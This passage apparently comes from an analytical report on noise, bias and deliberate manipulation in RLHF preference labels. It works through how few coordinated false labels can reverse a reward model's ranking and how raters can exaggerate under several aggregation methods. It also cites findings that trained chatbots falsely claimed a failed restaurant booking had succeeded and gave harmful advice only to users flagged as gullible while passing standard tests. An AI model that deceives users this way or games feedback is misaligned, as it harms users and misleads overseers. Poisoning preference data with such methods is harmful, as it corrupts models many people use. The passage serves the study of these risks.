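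The reply works well against the examples that depend on greater influence, but less well against those that depend on a growing audience or an outside sponsor, because either can give an ordinary contractor a reason to lie without changing the job. These cases require a rater with unusually strong convictions or a sponsor willing to risk exposure, so they probably involve few people. How much damage a few people could do depends on whether their influence is as small as their share of the labels.

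## How large noise and systematic bias are, and what the same number of wrong labels does

Preference data would contain many wrong labels even if nobody tried to steer a model. Whether developers should worry about a few deliberate lies among thousands of honest mistakes depends on which way the wrong labels push the model, as well as how many there are.

### Estimates from 1 to 48 percent

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many labels are suspect in five public datasets used to train reward models.

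| Dataset | Labeled by | Labels | Flagged as suspect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.8% |

For the three datasets that people labeled without AI help, the estimated share of wrong labels runs from under 4 percent to nearly 48 percent. The estimates come from Cleanlab, a program that searches for mistakes in labeled data. Cleanlab uses a model's predictions for examples whose labels the model hasn't seen, and flags a label when the model confidently predicts a different one. The prediction can be wrong, so a flagged label may still be right.

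This test can miss mistakes that most raters share, so an estimate of this kind mostly measures noise. If raters usually prefer long answers, the model learns to predict that preference and gives the biased labels a high probability. It may even flag a careful rater who chose a short answer because it was correct.

The highest figure, 47.8 percent for SHP, is probably not the true error rate. Coin flips would get about half the labels wrong, so a rate that high would make SHP almost useless. More likely, the model couldn't predict the labels. Pan and colleagues' method evaluates each answer by itself instead of comparing two, but an excellent answer can lose to a slightly better one, and a poor answer can beat a terrible one. A model given only one answer at a time would struggle to predict those results even if every rater had chosen correctly.

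### Disagreement that isn't error

A perfect model would also assign low probability to some honest labels. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, 73 of 100 raters preferred answer A and 27 preferred B. One group is wrong if the question is factual, but if it is a matter of taste, all 100 may have reported their own preferences accurately.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this disagreement follows a pattern. They asked 100 people to rate the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible) and to answer questions about their backgrounds and values. They chose many borderline prompts, so the raters disagreed more than they would have over ordinary prompts.

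People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. A model adjusted to an individual's judgments also predicted that person's ratings better, which would be impossible if people differed only through random mistakes.

But raters' traits explained only 2.3 percent of the variation, or 6.9 percent when the researchers allowed traits to act in combination, compared with 27.3 percent for features of the prompts. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation came from differences between prompts, which limited how much the traits could explain. Their results show that some disagreement reflects people's values, but not how much of the rest comes from error, passing moods or values that the questionnaires missed.

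### Answers without an opinion

One way to avoid this problem is to compare raters with themselves. If someone scores the same answer 10 one day and 100 another, differences between people can't explain the change.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran such comparisons on PluriHarms and on PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies. They found pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7 percent) were inconsistent. In PRISM, the main analysis found 136 of 683 (19.9 percent), but an appendix that applies the same similarity threshold to 43,933 pairs gives 54.9 percent. The typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of their pairs, which fits the appendix figure better.

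The researchers think many of these ratings don't express a preference. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research, where it means an answer people give without having a real opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random replies.

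To look for non-attitudes, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had scored an identical reply from the same model twice and differed by 15 points or more. They sorted the cases by what they thought had gone wrong:

| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
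| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

The 25 cases make up 57 percent of the table, but the researchers had picked all 44 because they were inconsistent, so the table can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The researchers also relied on their own sense of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about a given reply when they sorted the cases. A rater who wasn't paying attention might have given the same scores for "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, but passing a check doesn't guarantee attention to every later item.

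Raters can also be consistent and still make the average rating misleading. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean comforting. Each would give the same ratings a month later, but they would disagree with each other because of how the instructions are worded. Ghafouri and colleagues say that consistency tests cannot detect this, and recommend interviewing raters or comparing how different groups respond to the same items.

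### The 18.6 percent and the 13 points

Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that when a developer removes inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful changes for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings shift by over 13 points. These are their most quoted results, but the details in the paper support smaller effects.

The researchers first grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They then calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

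inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected if the same number of that rater's scores were picked at random

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.19 points higher for harm, on average, than the less consistent half. If a developer kept only the more consistent half, the overall average would rise by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

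To reach a verdict on each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from the whole group, draws from the consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and draws from the inconsistent half reversed it on 11. The 18.6 percent seems to be the sum of these reversals, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 percent. Removing only the inconsistent raters would change 17 verdicts, or 11.3 percent.

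Even so, one verdict in nine is a large change for quality control to make. It also isn't clear that the new verdicts are better, because themes contain both mild and severe prompts, and a careful rater who tells them apart can have a high inconsistency ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

The less consistent raters in the study were also more permissive, so their ratings added noise and also pulled the average in one direction. A company couldn't easily have screened them out in advance, because age, education, politics and the other traits in the data predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

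### Mistakes that raters share

Two pairs of PluriHarms prompts show the difference between noise and systematic bias. Each pair makes what Ghafouri and colleagues consider the same request in different words. In the pair that asks how to find weaknesses in an app, 22.2 percent of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart. The average scores were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual inconsistencies almost completely canceled out.

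The other pair asks for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Here 24.2 percent of raters were more than 30 points apart, which is nearly the same rate. But the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The wording pushed people in the same direction, and more raters would only have measured the 15-point difference more precisely. (A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and someone else might find the first reactor request more alarming for good reason.)

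Flattery is the best-known bias in preference data. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) review earlier work in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's stated views, and theoretical work on how training can amplify such a preference. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, is consistent with this.

Raters can reward unwarranted confidence for a similar reason, since they often can't check whether an answer is true. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, cite research on models that learned to convince people that their wrong answers were right. In their own simulations, a chatbot that had failed to book a restaurant table learned to tell the user it had succeeded. Users couldn't see the failed attempt and tended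 to rate an honest error message badly.

The AI models that developers use in place of raters also have a length bias. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a small reward model's disagreements with people were concentrated on wordy answers and particular formatting. Replacing some raters with such a model would therefore not remove the length bias that Lambert lists for human data. All these findings show the direction of the errors more clearly than their number.

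Working conditions might also create shared errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that stressful or distressing work could change which answers raters reward, but they have not yet measured this. If they are right, averaging across raters would not remove the errors, because many raters would be under similar strain.

Shared conditions would also make each label less informative. If the errors in any two labels have a correlation of c, then by a standard formula, n labels contain about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With 10,000 labels and a correlation of 0.01, that is about 99 independent labels.

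### A thousand wrong votes

Suppose 10,000 raters compare answers A and B, and 6,000 prefer A. If 1,000 raters, picked at random, record the opposite of their preference, about 600 votes move from A to B and 400 move from B to A. A still wins with about 5,800 votes. If all 1,000 wrong votes move from A to B, the result is a tie. If only 5,200 raters prefer A, 200 wrong votes in that direction are enough to produce a tie.

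| Honest votes for A | Wrong votes | A's total if errors are random | A's total if all move from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1,000 | 5,800 | 5,000 |
| 5,200 | 200 | 5,192 | 5,000 |

The arithmetic is the same whether the votes moved because raters like long answers or because they joined a plot.

A reward model trained only on these votes would also show this effect. The gap between its scores for A and B would be the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's votes to B's. With honest votes, the gap is 0.41. A thousand random errors shrink it to 0.32, which still ranks A first, while a thousand errors that all favor B reduce it to zero.

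In general, if a share p of raters honestly favor A and a share e of all votes are wrong, then

A's share with random errors = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

A's share with one-way errors = p − e

Random errors shrink A's lead but, on average, don't reverse it unless more than half the votes are wrong. One-way errors reverse it as soon as e exceeds p − 1/2. A one-way error does as much damage as five random ones in the first row of the table, and as much as 25 random ones in the second row, where opinion is more evenly divided.

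Developers can compensate for random errors by buying more labels, but this doesn't work for one-way errors. If a fraction e of labels are randomly wrong, measuring a nearly even preference as precisely as with error-free labels takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many. The 3.6 percent error rate that Pan and colleagues estimated for HelpSteer requires about 16 percent more labels. A rate of 20 percent requires 2.8 times as many, and HH-RLHF's 39 percent, if it were all random error, would require about 20 times as many.

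Noise can also make manipulation easier, even though the manipulators' lies make up a small share of the errors in a noisy dataset. With 39 percent random errors, A's 6,000 votes would fall to about 5,220. Manipulators would then have to move only 220 of the recorded votes to produce a tie, instead of 1,000.

However, not every vote from a bad rater is wrong. Someone who clicks at random to save effort picks the honest answer half the time by luck, so a thousand random clickers would leave A with 5,900 votes. A thousand plotters who want B to win would also change fewer than a thousand votes, because some of them honestly prefer B. If their honest opinions match everyone else's, they change 600 votes and leave A with 5,400. They would need about 1,670 people for a tie.

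The skeptics' strongest quantitative point is that biases affecting everyone can easily move more votes than a conspiracy could, because nobody has to recruit the raters. If B is longer than A and length sways one in six of A's supporters, a thousand votes move to B without any planning.

### Training on wrong labels

Reward models learn from many different comparisons, so correct labels on similar answers can make up for a wrong one. Experiments show that this happens, and that reward models can also memorize the wrong label.

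Pan and colleagues took the three datasets with the lowest estimates of suspect labels, converted the scores to good or bad, and flipped 20 percent of the training labels. They trained reward models on these labels and tested them on unaltered data. They measured R², the share of the variation in the test labels that a model predicts, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary training reached 0.09 on HelpSteer, 0.40 on UltraFeedback and 0.64 on PKU-SafeRLHF. A new method that ignores labels when they conflict with those on similar answers reached 0.31, 0.46 and 0.77. Both methods used the same flawed labels, so the lower scores from ordinary training show that it had learned some of the errors.

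With the new method, raising the share of flipped labels from 5 to 20 percent lowered R² only slightly on two of the datasets, from 0.79 to 0.77 on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 0.47 to 0.46 on UltraFeedback. On HelpSteer, R² fell further, from 0.38 to 0.31.

The researchers also tried uneven errors, flipping 10 percent of the labels in one direction and 20 percent in the other. The results were almost the same as with 15 percent in both directions. On PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, the result was 0.78 in every case. But these errors were only mildly lopsided, and they didn't favor a particular subject or opinion. A rater who lies about investment advice would flip labels on one topic in one direction, which is a harder test.

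Frankel and colleagues came closer to testing systematic bias. They kept the human labels for 5 percent of a set of comparisons and had another model label the rest. Then they trained a reward model on all the labels and measured how often it picked the answer people preferred.

| Share of the labeling model's choices that matched people's | Accuracy after pooling all labels |
|---|---|
| 82% | 71% |
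| 74% | 68% |
| 66% | 64% |
| 50% | 55% |

Training on the human labels alone gave 66 percent. Adding labels that contradicted people 18 percent of the time still improved the result, because there were 19 times as many of them as human labels. Adding labels that contradicted people 34 percent of the time made it slightly worse. Small differences may be due to chance, though, since Frankel and colleagues' method for correcting biased labels scored higher with the 74 percent model than with the better 82 percent one.

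The researchers also tested randomly flipped labels and again found that adding flawed labels to human ones improved accuracy. When people had labeled only 1 percent of the comparisons and 20 percent of the other labels were randomly wrong, the correction method reached 77 percent accuracy, compared with 64 percent for the human labels alone. This test used a different share of human labels from the one with biased models, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the errors' direction. Computers also generated the wrong labels in both experiments. The vote example shows more clearly why direction matters, but the experiments are better evidence of how many flawed labels a reward model can tolerate.

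A manipulation can also succeed with little effect on average accuracy. If one test question in a thousand is about cryptocurrency, a reward model that gets every such question wrong loses at most a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

### Two percent of users

Williams and colleagues found that a small group can affect a chatbot's behavior without outvoting anyone, because the chatbot can give different people different answers.

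They trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one set of conversations, users described personal problems such as drug cravings or anger. Most users rated sensible advice highly, but 2 percent gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behavior. The chatbot also received notes on each user's history, which suggested whether the user was gullible or independent.

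After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behavior in the susceptible users and behaved well with the others. A chef named Mateo asked for help because he kept shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the chatbot praised him for facing the problem and offered to help him find its causes. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were to blame and that he should assert his dominance.

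The other 98 percent of users couldn't correct this, because they never received the harmful answers. Standard tests didn't detect it, since with 2 percent of users susceptible, the model's scores for flattery and toxic language were about the same as before training. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the training data.

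These users weren't trying to steer the model, but if two percent of users had deliberately rewarded harmful advice, the effect could have been the same. Williams and colleagues list malicious feedback, a liking for validation and a failure to think about long-term consequences as possible sources of such ratings.

The simulation made the chatbot's task fairly easy, since the notes identified the susceptible users. In some follow-up experiments with subtler clues, it had more trouble telling the groups apart. The problem is also less serious with paid raters because, as Williams and colleagues note, a model generally has no information about which rater will judge its answer, so it can't tailor its behavior to that person.

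### Choosing where to lie

A manipulator can choose which questions to mislabel, unlike a careless or biased rater. Suppose ten questions each receive 10,000 votes between answers A and B. A has 6,000 votes on nine of them and 5,200 on the tenth. If 200 votes are wrongly switched from A to B, spread evenly across the questions, A loses 20 on each and no result changes. A manipulator who switches 200 votes on the tenth question alone can force a tie.

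Honest mistakes also sometimes cluster on close questions. Pan and colleagues expect more errors on complex or ambiguous prompts, which often divide opinion. But confused raters don't all favor the same answer unless something else, such as its length, pushes them toward it.

Manipulators can also respond to what the developer does. If a developer corrects for a bias toward long answers, the biased raters won't start favoring some other irrelevant feature to get around the correction, whereas a manipulator might. Pan and colleagues' filter relies on correct labels agreeing with the labels on similar answers more often than wrong ones do, and they warn that this may not hold if an adversary makes false labels look like a consistent pattern. Ten raters who give the same false verdict on one subject could create such a pattern if few other people label that subject.

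Manipulators choose which side to favor, so they can cancel each other's votes, as supporters of two rival companies might. Two raters who both like long answers would push the results in the same direction. Manipulators who want to target close questions also have to know which ones are close. Contractors rarely see anyone else's labels, but anyone can see on a public leaderboard which models are nearly tied.

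## How far one rater or a small group can move a trained model

A majority vote between two answers gives raters no reason to lie. Suppose 101 raters choose between answers A and B, and the developer trains the model to give whichever answer gets more votes. A rater who wants B can't do better than vote for B, since a vote for A could only help A win.

This argument assumes that the developer asks raters which answer they want. If the developer instead asks which answer gives better advice, the cryptocurrency owner still has a reason to answer falsely, even under majority voting. Most theoretical work on manipulation leaves this case out, because it counts a label as false only if it departs from what the rater wants the model to do. A proof that nobody gains by lying in this sense does not rule out manipulation by a rater who is asked to judge accuracy but pursues their own interests instead.

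Adding questions doesn't give raters a reason to lie if each vote affects only its own question. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves this for raters whose total benefit is the sum of their benefits from each question's result. Each rater does best on every question by voting for the answer they want, so honest voting is also best overall.

A developer can't hold a vote on every question users will ask, so a reward model has to learn from a limited set of comparisons and generalize to new answers. As a result, a label on one pair of answers can change the ranking of another pair. Some training methods also take account of how strongly raters feel, which lets raters exaggerate. For example, a rater who thinks an answer deserves a 3 can report a 0 to bring down the average.

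### How a lie about B and C can help A

Suppose 100 raters have the following opinions about three answers, and each rater labels all three pairs:

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | B | C |
| 30 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | B | A |

Suppose raters prefer response A to response B by 60 votes to 40, A to C by the same margin, and B to C by 90 to 10. A reward model fitted to these labels would still give B the highest score. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C, which imply that 54 percent of raters prefer B to A, when only 40 percent do. No set of three scores can match all three results, and B's large win over C raises B's score.

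This example comes from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which proves that when raters disagree, standard preference learning always ranks answers by the Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each option by its average support against the others. Here A averages 60 percent, B 65 percent and C 25 percent. The ranking follows this rule because, at the best possible fit, the model's predicted wins for each answer add up to that answer's actual wins. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the answer with the most actual wins gets the highest score. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can fail to pick an option that beats every other one head to head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes.

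Social choice theorists have also long known that the Borda count, which ranks options by their average win rate, can reward lying, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters have a reason to misreport. All the raters in their example are honest, but A's supporters could help A by lying. They already choose A in every comparison that includes it, but they can still lower B's average by misreporting their preference between B and C. If 11 of them falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's win over C shrinks to 79 votes against 21. B's average falls to 59.5 percent, just below A's 60 percent, and the reward model ranks A first. This requires changing only 11 of the 300 labels, or 3.7 percent.

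The other side can lie too. The ten raters who rank C first prefer B to A, so they might falsely report that they prefer B to C. A's supporters would then need 21 liars instead of 11.

Lying can backfire if too many raters do it. Suppose 54 raters rank A first, 36 rank B first and 10 rank C first. A wins if between 29 and 51 of its supporters lie about B and C. If all 54 lie, C wins, which is their least favorite answer. Raters who can't see each other's labels would struggle to get the number right.

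Some people might lie like this for sympathetic reasons. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, because the Borda count ignores how much each choice matters to a person. This slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money. Those students would have good reason to mark down every rival answer, whatever they thought of it.

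The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly from all possible answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. In practice, A's supporters can't lie about B and C unless someone asks them to compare the two. The model also keeps changing while the developer collects labels, so it may soon stop producing the answers worth lying about.

### Pretending to dislike what someone else likes

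Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's labels. Other methods estimate preferences separately for different raters, partly to serve people whose tastes differ from the majority's. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* examines one such method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, which estimates how much each rater values each answer and chooses the answer with the highest total.

The paper gives an example with two raters and two answers. Each answer is scored on two features, say brevity and warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, and answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. A rater's value for an answer is a weighted sum of these scores. The first rater cares only about brevity, with weights (1, 0), and the second cares only about warmth, with weights (0, 1).

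| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the first rater | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| True value to the second rater | 1/2 | 0 |
| **True total** | **1** | **3/4** |
| Value the first rater claims, with weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| **Total with the false claim** | **1/2** | **3/4** |

If both raters are honest, the method chooses A. Suppose the first rater instead reports the weights (1, −1), pretending to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. The claimed value of A drops to zero, and the method chooses B. The first rater gains 1/4 and the second loses 1/2, so the true total falls from 1 to 3/4.

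Raters in this setup compare answers rather than state their weights, and the Bradley–Terry formula links the weights to their choices. An honest first rater would choose B over A about 56 percent of the time, and the liar about 68 percent. If two answers were equally brief, the honest rater would pick at random, while the liar would lean toward the colder one. Neither pattern would look strange to a developer who expects tastes to differ.

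The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that tries to make the least satisfied rater as happy as possible. This time the second rater cares equally about brevity and warmth, so A is worth 1/2 to both raters, and B is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second. Honest reports lead to A. If the first rater again pretends to hate warmth, A appears to leave them with nothing, and the method switches to B to protect them. The least satisfied rater's value falls from 1/2 to 3/8. (The total actually rises from 1 to 1 1/8, so whether the lie did harm depends on what the developer wanted to achieve.)

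### One rater against ten

In the worst case, a single rater who lies can do much more damage than this. The published abstract of *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the possible misalignment as "arbitrarily large".

The proof works roughly as follows. Suppose ten raters each value answer A at almost 1 and answer B at 0, while an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. A should win easily, with a total of almost 10. But B also has a feature that nobody cares about, such as an unusual layout. The eleventh rater pretends to care only about the layout and claims that it makes B worth 10. That is slightly more than A's total, so Pessimistic Social Welfare chooses B. The liar gains 0.01, and the ten honest raters each lose almost 1.

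If one contractor could do this in practice, the skeptical case would fail. The $1 million threshold was based on a rater who could bring about a thousandth of the desired change. If a rater could bring about all of it, the threshold would be $1,000.

The example depends heavily on letting one rater claim to care ten times as much as anyone else. The paper limits the strength of every rater's preferences equally, but the honest raters use only a tenth of that limit. If the developer rescaled all 11 raters' preferences to the same maximum strength, A would win by about ten to one.

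The lie does so much damage partly because the model has only two answers to choose from. Suppose it could write a third answer worth 0.71 to each honest rater, with 71 percent of B's layout feature. The total claimed value would be about 14.2, so the method would choose this compromise. The honest raters would lose 29 percent of the value instead of nearly all of it. Chatbots can usually write compromises, especially when the liar claims to care strongly about something as harmless as a layout.

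The eleventh rater needs to know which feature B has that its rivals lack. They don't need to know exactly how strongly the other raters feel, because they can claim the maximum. They also need a developer who tracks who gave each label and collects enough labels from each person to estimate their preferences accurately. The proof assumes unlimited labels from every rater.

It is less clear how much the result depends on the assumption that a rater's values are a weighted sum of known features. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* makes the same assumption and notes that it can hold exactly if the developer trains only a final linear layer on top of a fixed model. Training a whole network also changes the features, which could help or hinder a rater who lies. In one respect, raters have less freedom in the proof than in practice, because they can imitate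 someone with different preferences but cannot decide on honest labels and then flip selected ones.

The result therefore applies to particular methods. A developer who estimates each rater's preferences, and trusts what raters say about how strongly they hold them, can give one person far more influence than their share of the labels. The same paper proves that removing every reason to lie also has drawbacks.

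### Exaggeration in ordinary RLHF

Pooling the labels limits this influence but still leaves raters a reason to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that an ordinary RLHF model has the same average effect as picking a random rater for each question and copying that rater's choice, provided the training comparisons resemble the choices the model will face later. Under that procedure, a rater who supplied 1 percent of the labels would make 1 percent of the choices.

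That rater can still gain by sounding more certain than they are. If answer A is worth one point more than B to them, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that they would choose A 73 percent of the time if they answered honestly. By always choosing A, they would raise the model's chance of choosing it by 1 percent of the remaining 27 percentage points, or 0.27 percentage points. This assumes that the model can fit this comparison without affecting how it fits others.

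| How much more A is worth to the rater | Honest choices of A | Rise in the model's chance of choosing A | Average gain to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.48 points | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27 points | 0.0027 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.12 points | 0.0024 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.01 points | 0.0003 |

Exaggeration moves the model most when the rater barely has a preference, but then the rater has little to gain. When the preference is very strong, the rater already chooses the preferred answer almost every time, which leaves little room to exaggerate. The paper proves that more exaggeration always helps the rater at least a little, so no amount of exaggeration is optimal. It also proves that the room for exaggeration shrinks exponentially as honest choices become more consistent, and disappears if raters always choose the answer they prefer.

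It is debatable whether this exaggeration is dishonest. Choosing A every time is just more careful work if the rater's 27 choices of B were slips, but it hides how close the decision was if they reflected mixed feelings. In either case, a developer couldn't prove that any single label was false. If everyone exaggerated, the model would learn how many people favored each answer but not how much they cared, which would be worst for small groups with strong preferences.

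This result differs from the Borda example, in which 11 raters with perfectly consistent preferences gained by lying, because the two analyses assume different uses of the scores. In the Borda example, the model gives whichever answer has the highest score, so moving A from second place to first greatly benefits its supporters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* instead adds up how well the model chooses between the answers in every pair, including B and C. A's supporters actually prefer B to C, so their lie makes some of those choices worse for them, and they lose overall. Training usually falls between these extremes, because developers push a model toward high-scoring answers but also limit how far it can move from its starting point. Lying benefits raters more when developers push harder.

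### Groups that overstate their size

Sun and colleagues also simulated how much a group of customers who share a model could gain by exaggerating. Each group reported its size and a complete reward model, and the provider picked the language model with the highest total value after subtracting a penalty for departing from the starting model.

In one simulation, four members cared about helpfulness, five about harmlessness and three about humor. Each member's value could range from 0 to 1. The researchers varied the size that the helpfulness group claimed and kept the other two groups honest.

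| Size claimed by the first group | Share of all claimed members | Value to the first group | Value to all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.00 | 6.51 |
| 4 (true) | 33% | 1.05 | 6.94 |
| 6 | 43% | 1.05 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 50% | 3.54 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 60% | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The first group more than tripled the value it received by doubling its claimed size, while the total value across groups fell by about a third. When it tripled its claimed size, the other groups received nothing. Claiming six members instead of four had no effect, probably because the provider was choosing from a limited set of ready-made models. In real training, a small exaggeration might have a small effect instead of none.

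A group that already has half the members gains less by overstating its size. With groups of three, two and one members, the largest could raise its value only from 2.66 to 3.00, and the total barely changed.

Groups can also lie about their preferences without overstating their size. Sun and colleagues let a group exaggerate its differences from the others by giving its own scores more weight and subtracting part of the others' scores. In a simulation with groups of three, one and four, a strong enough exaggeration raised the first group's value from 0.79 to 2.66 and lowered the total from 5.37 to 3.54. A milder one achieved nothing. They also found that both kinds of lie could benefit the group in tests with two groups and versions of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta.

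A group needs some knowledge of what the other groups want to subtract their scores, but the hospital that understated the value of an answer it mildly disliked needed no such knowledge. Sun and colleagues prove that a group that likes some answers better than others, and sees at least a little value in all of them, gains by understating the value of its least favorite answer, whatever the other groups report. The proof assumes that the model keeps some chance of giving every answer and that the group doesn't have to pay for its influence. This result weakens the argument that developers are protected because raters don't know each other's ratings, at least when groups can report numerical values.

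A computer chose the false reports in these experiments, and the groups were large and could submit complete reward models. A contractor who labels one pair at a time has far less control.

### How many bad labels are enough

In the earlier vote among 10,000 raters, about 1,670 plotters could force a tie when 60 percent of raters honestly preferred A. The same calculation works for any level of support. Suppose a fraction p of raters honestly prefer A to B, and a group whose opinions match everyone else's agrees to vote for B every time. If the group makes up a fraction s of the raters, A's support falls to p(1 − s). The group can force a tie when

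s = 1 − 1/(2p)

If 52 percent of raters prefer A, the group needs 3.8 percent of them, and if 50.5 percent do, it needs only 1 percent.

These are shares of the labels on one subject. If a subject accounts for one label in a hundred, 3.8 percent of its labels are 0.038 percent of the whole dataset. The result about copying a random rater can also be applied to a single subject, since the developer can draw the rater from those who labeled that kind of question. Labels on related subjects would dilute the group's influence if the reward model learned from them too.

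The formula doesn't apply to a model that can give different users different answers. Williams and colleagues trained such a chatbot, and 2 percent of users were enough to shift its behavior without winning any overall vote.

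## Whether raters misreport in experiments, on open platforms and in paid work

Theory can show when a rater would gain by lying, but few raters know enough to work this out. They may lie without gaining anything or stay honest when lying would benefit them. The most controlled evidence of how people behave comes from laboratory games in which an AI learns from their choices.

### Giving up money to train an AI

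The ultimatum game is a standard test of how people respond to unfairness. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. People tend to reject offers of less than about 30 percent of the total, although someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the game to test whether people behave differently when an AI is learning from them. In the first experiment, 213 online participants each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session. In every round, these participants saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI". The researchers told the other 103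 nothing about training.

The participants who were training the AI rejected more offers of $3 or less, which the researchers classed as unfair, than the other group did, but treated larger offers about the same. They may have wanted a more generous opponent. The later session promised a higher bonus, and if it also paid for a single round, an AI that offered $5 instead of $3 would have earned them an extra 30 cents.

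In a second experiment, some participants were told that only other people would face the AI, which removed this motive. These participants still rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and about as many as participants who expected to face the AI themselves. The table gives the differences in standard deviations (a measure of how much people within a group typically vary), converted approximately from the paper's test statistics.

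| Experiment | Who would face the AI | People training it | Extra rejection of unfair offers, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The participant | 110 | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Second | The participant | 127 | 0.62 |
| Second | Only other people | 107 | 0.69 |

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report the same behavior across five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU.

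The participants who would never face the AI are the most relevant to steering. They gave up money while training it, even though they couldn't profit directly from making it fairer. This counts against measuring the value of changing a model only by what the rater personally earns. However, Treiman and colleagues suggest that participants might still have hoped for a return, training the AI to be fair to others because they believed others were doing the same for them.

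Participants sacrificed very little money, though. The researchers picked one round at random and paid 5 percent of what the participant had earned in it, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was picked and nothing otherwise. If each amount appeared equally often, a person who rejected every unfair offer gave up 5 cents on average. The contractor in the skeptics' example faced an expected loss of $1,000, 20,000 times as much. Treiman and colleagues cite research in which people accept more unfair offers as the stakes rise, and they don't know whether the effect would persist at higher stakes.

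The five-cent stake in the experiments is much closer to the stakes for user clicks and Arena votes, where people lose almost nothing by misreporting. The experiments therefore make it more plausible that some users and voters misreport to change the model, but they provide little evidence about contractors, who have jobs to protect.

Only people in the training groups saw the webcam picture, and they may have behaved more virtuously because they felt watched. The experiments can't separate this effect from a wish to influence the AI.

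### Steering or a sincere opinion

Whether turning down $3 counts as misreporting depends on what the developer wants the AI to learn. If the developer wants it to predict which offers people normally accept, participants who reject offers they would otherwise take will mislead it. But the same rejection may be the most honest answer available if the developer wants to know how an AI ought to treat people. Nobody told the participants how the AI would learn from their choices, so they had to guess which of these the researchers wanted.

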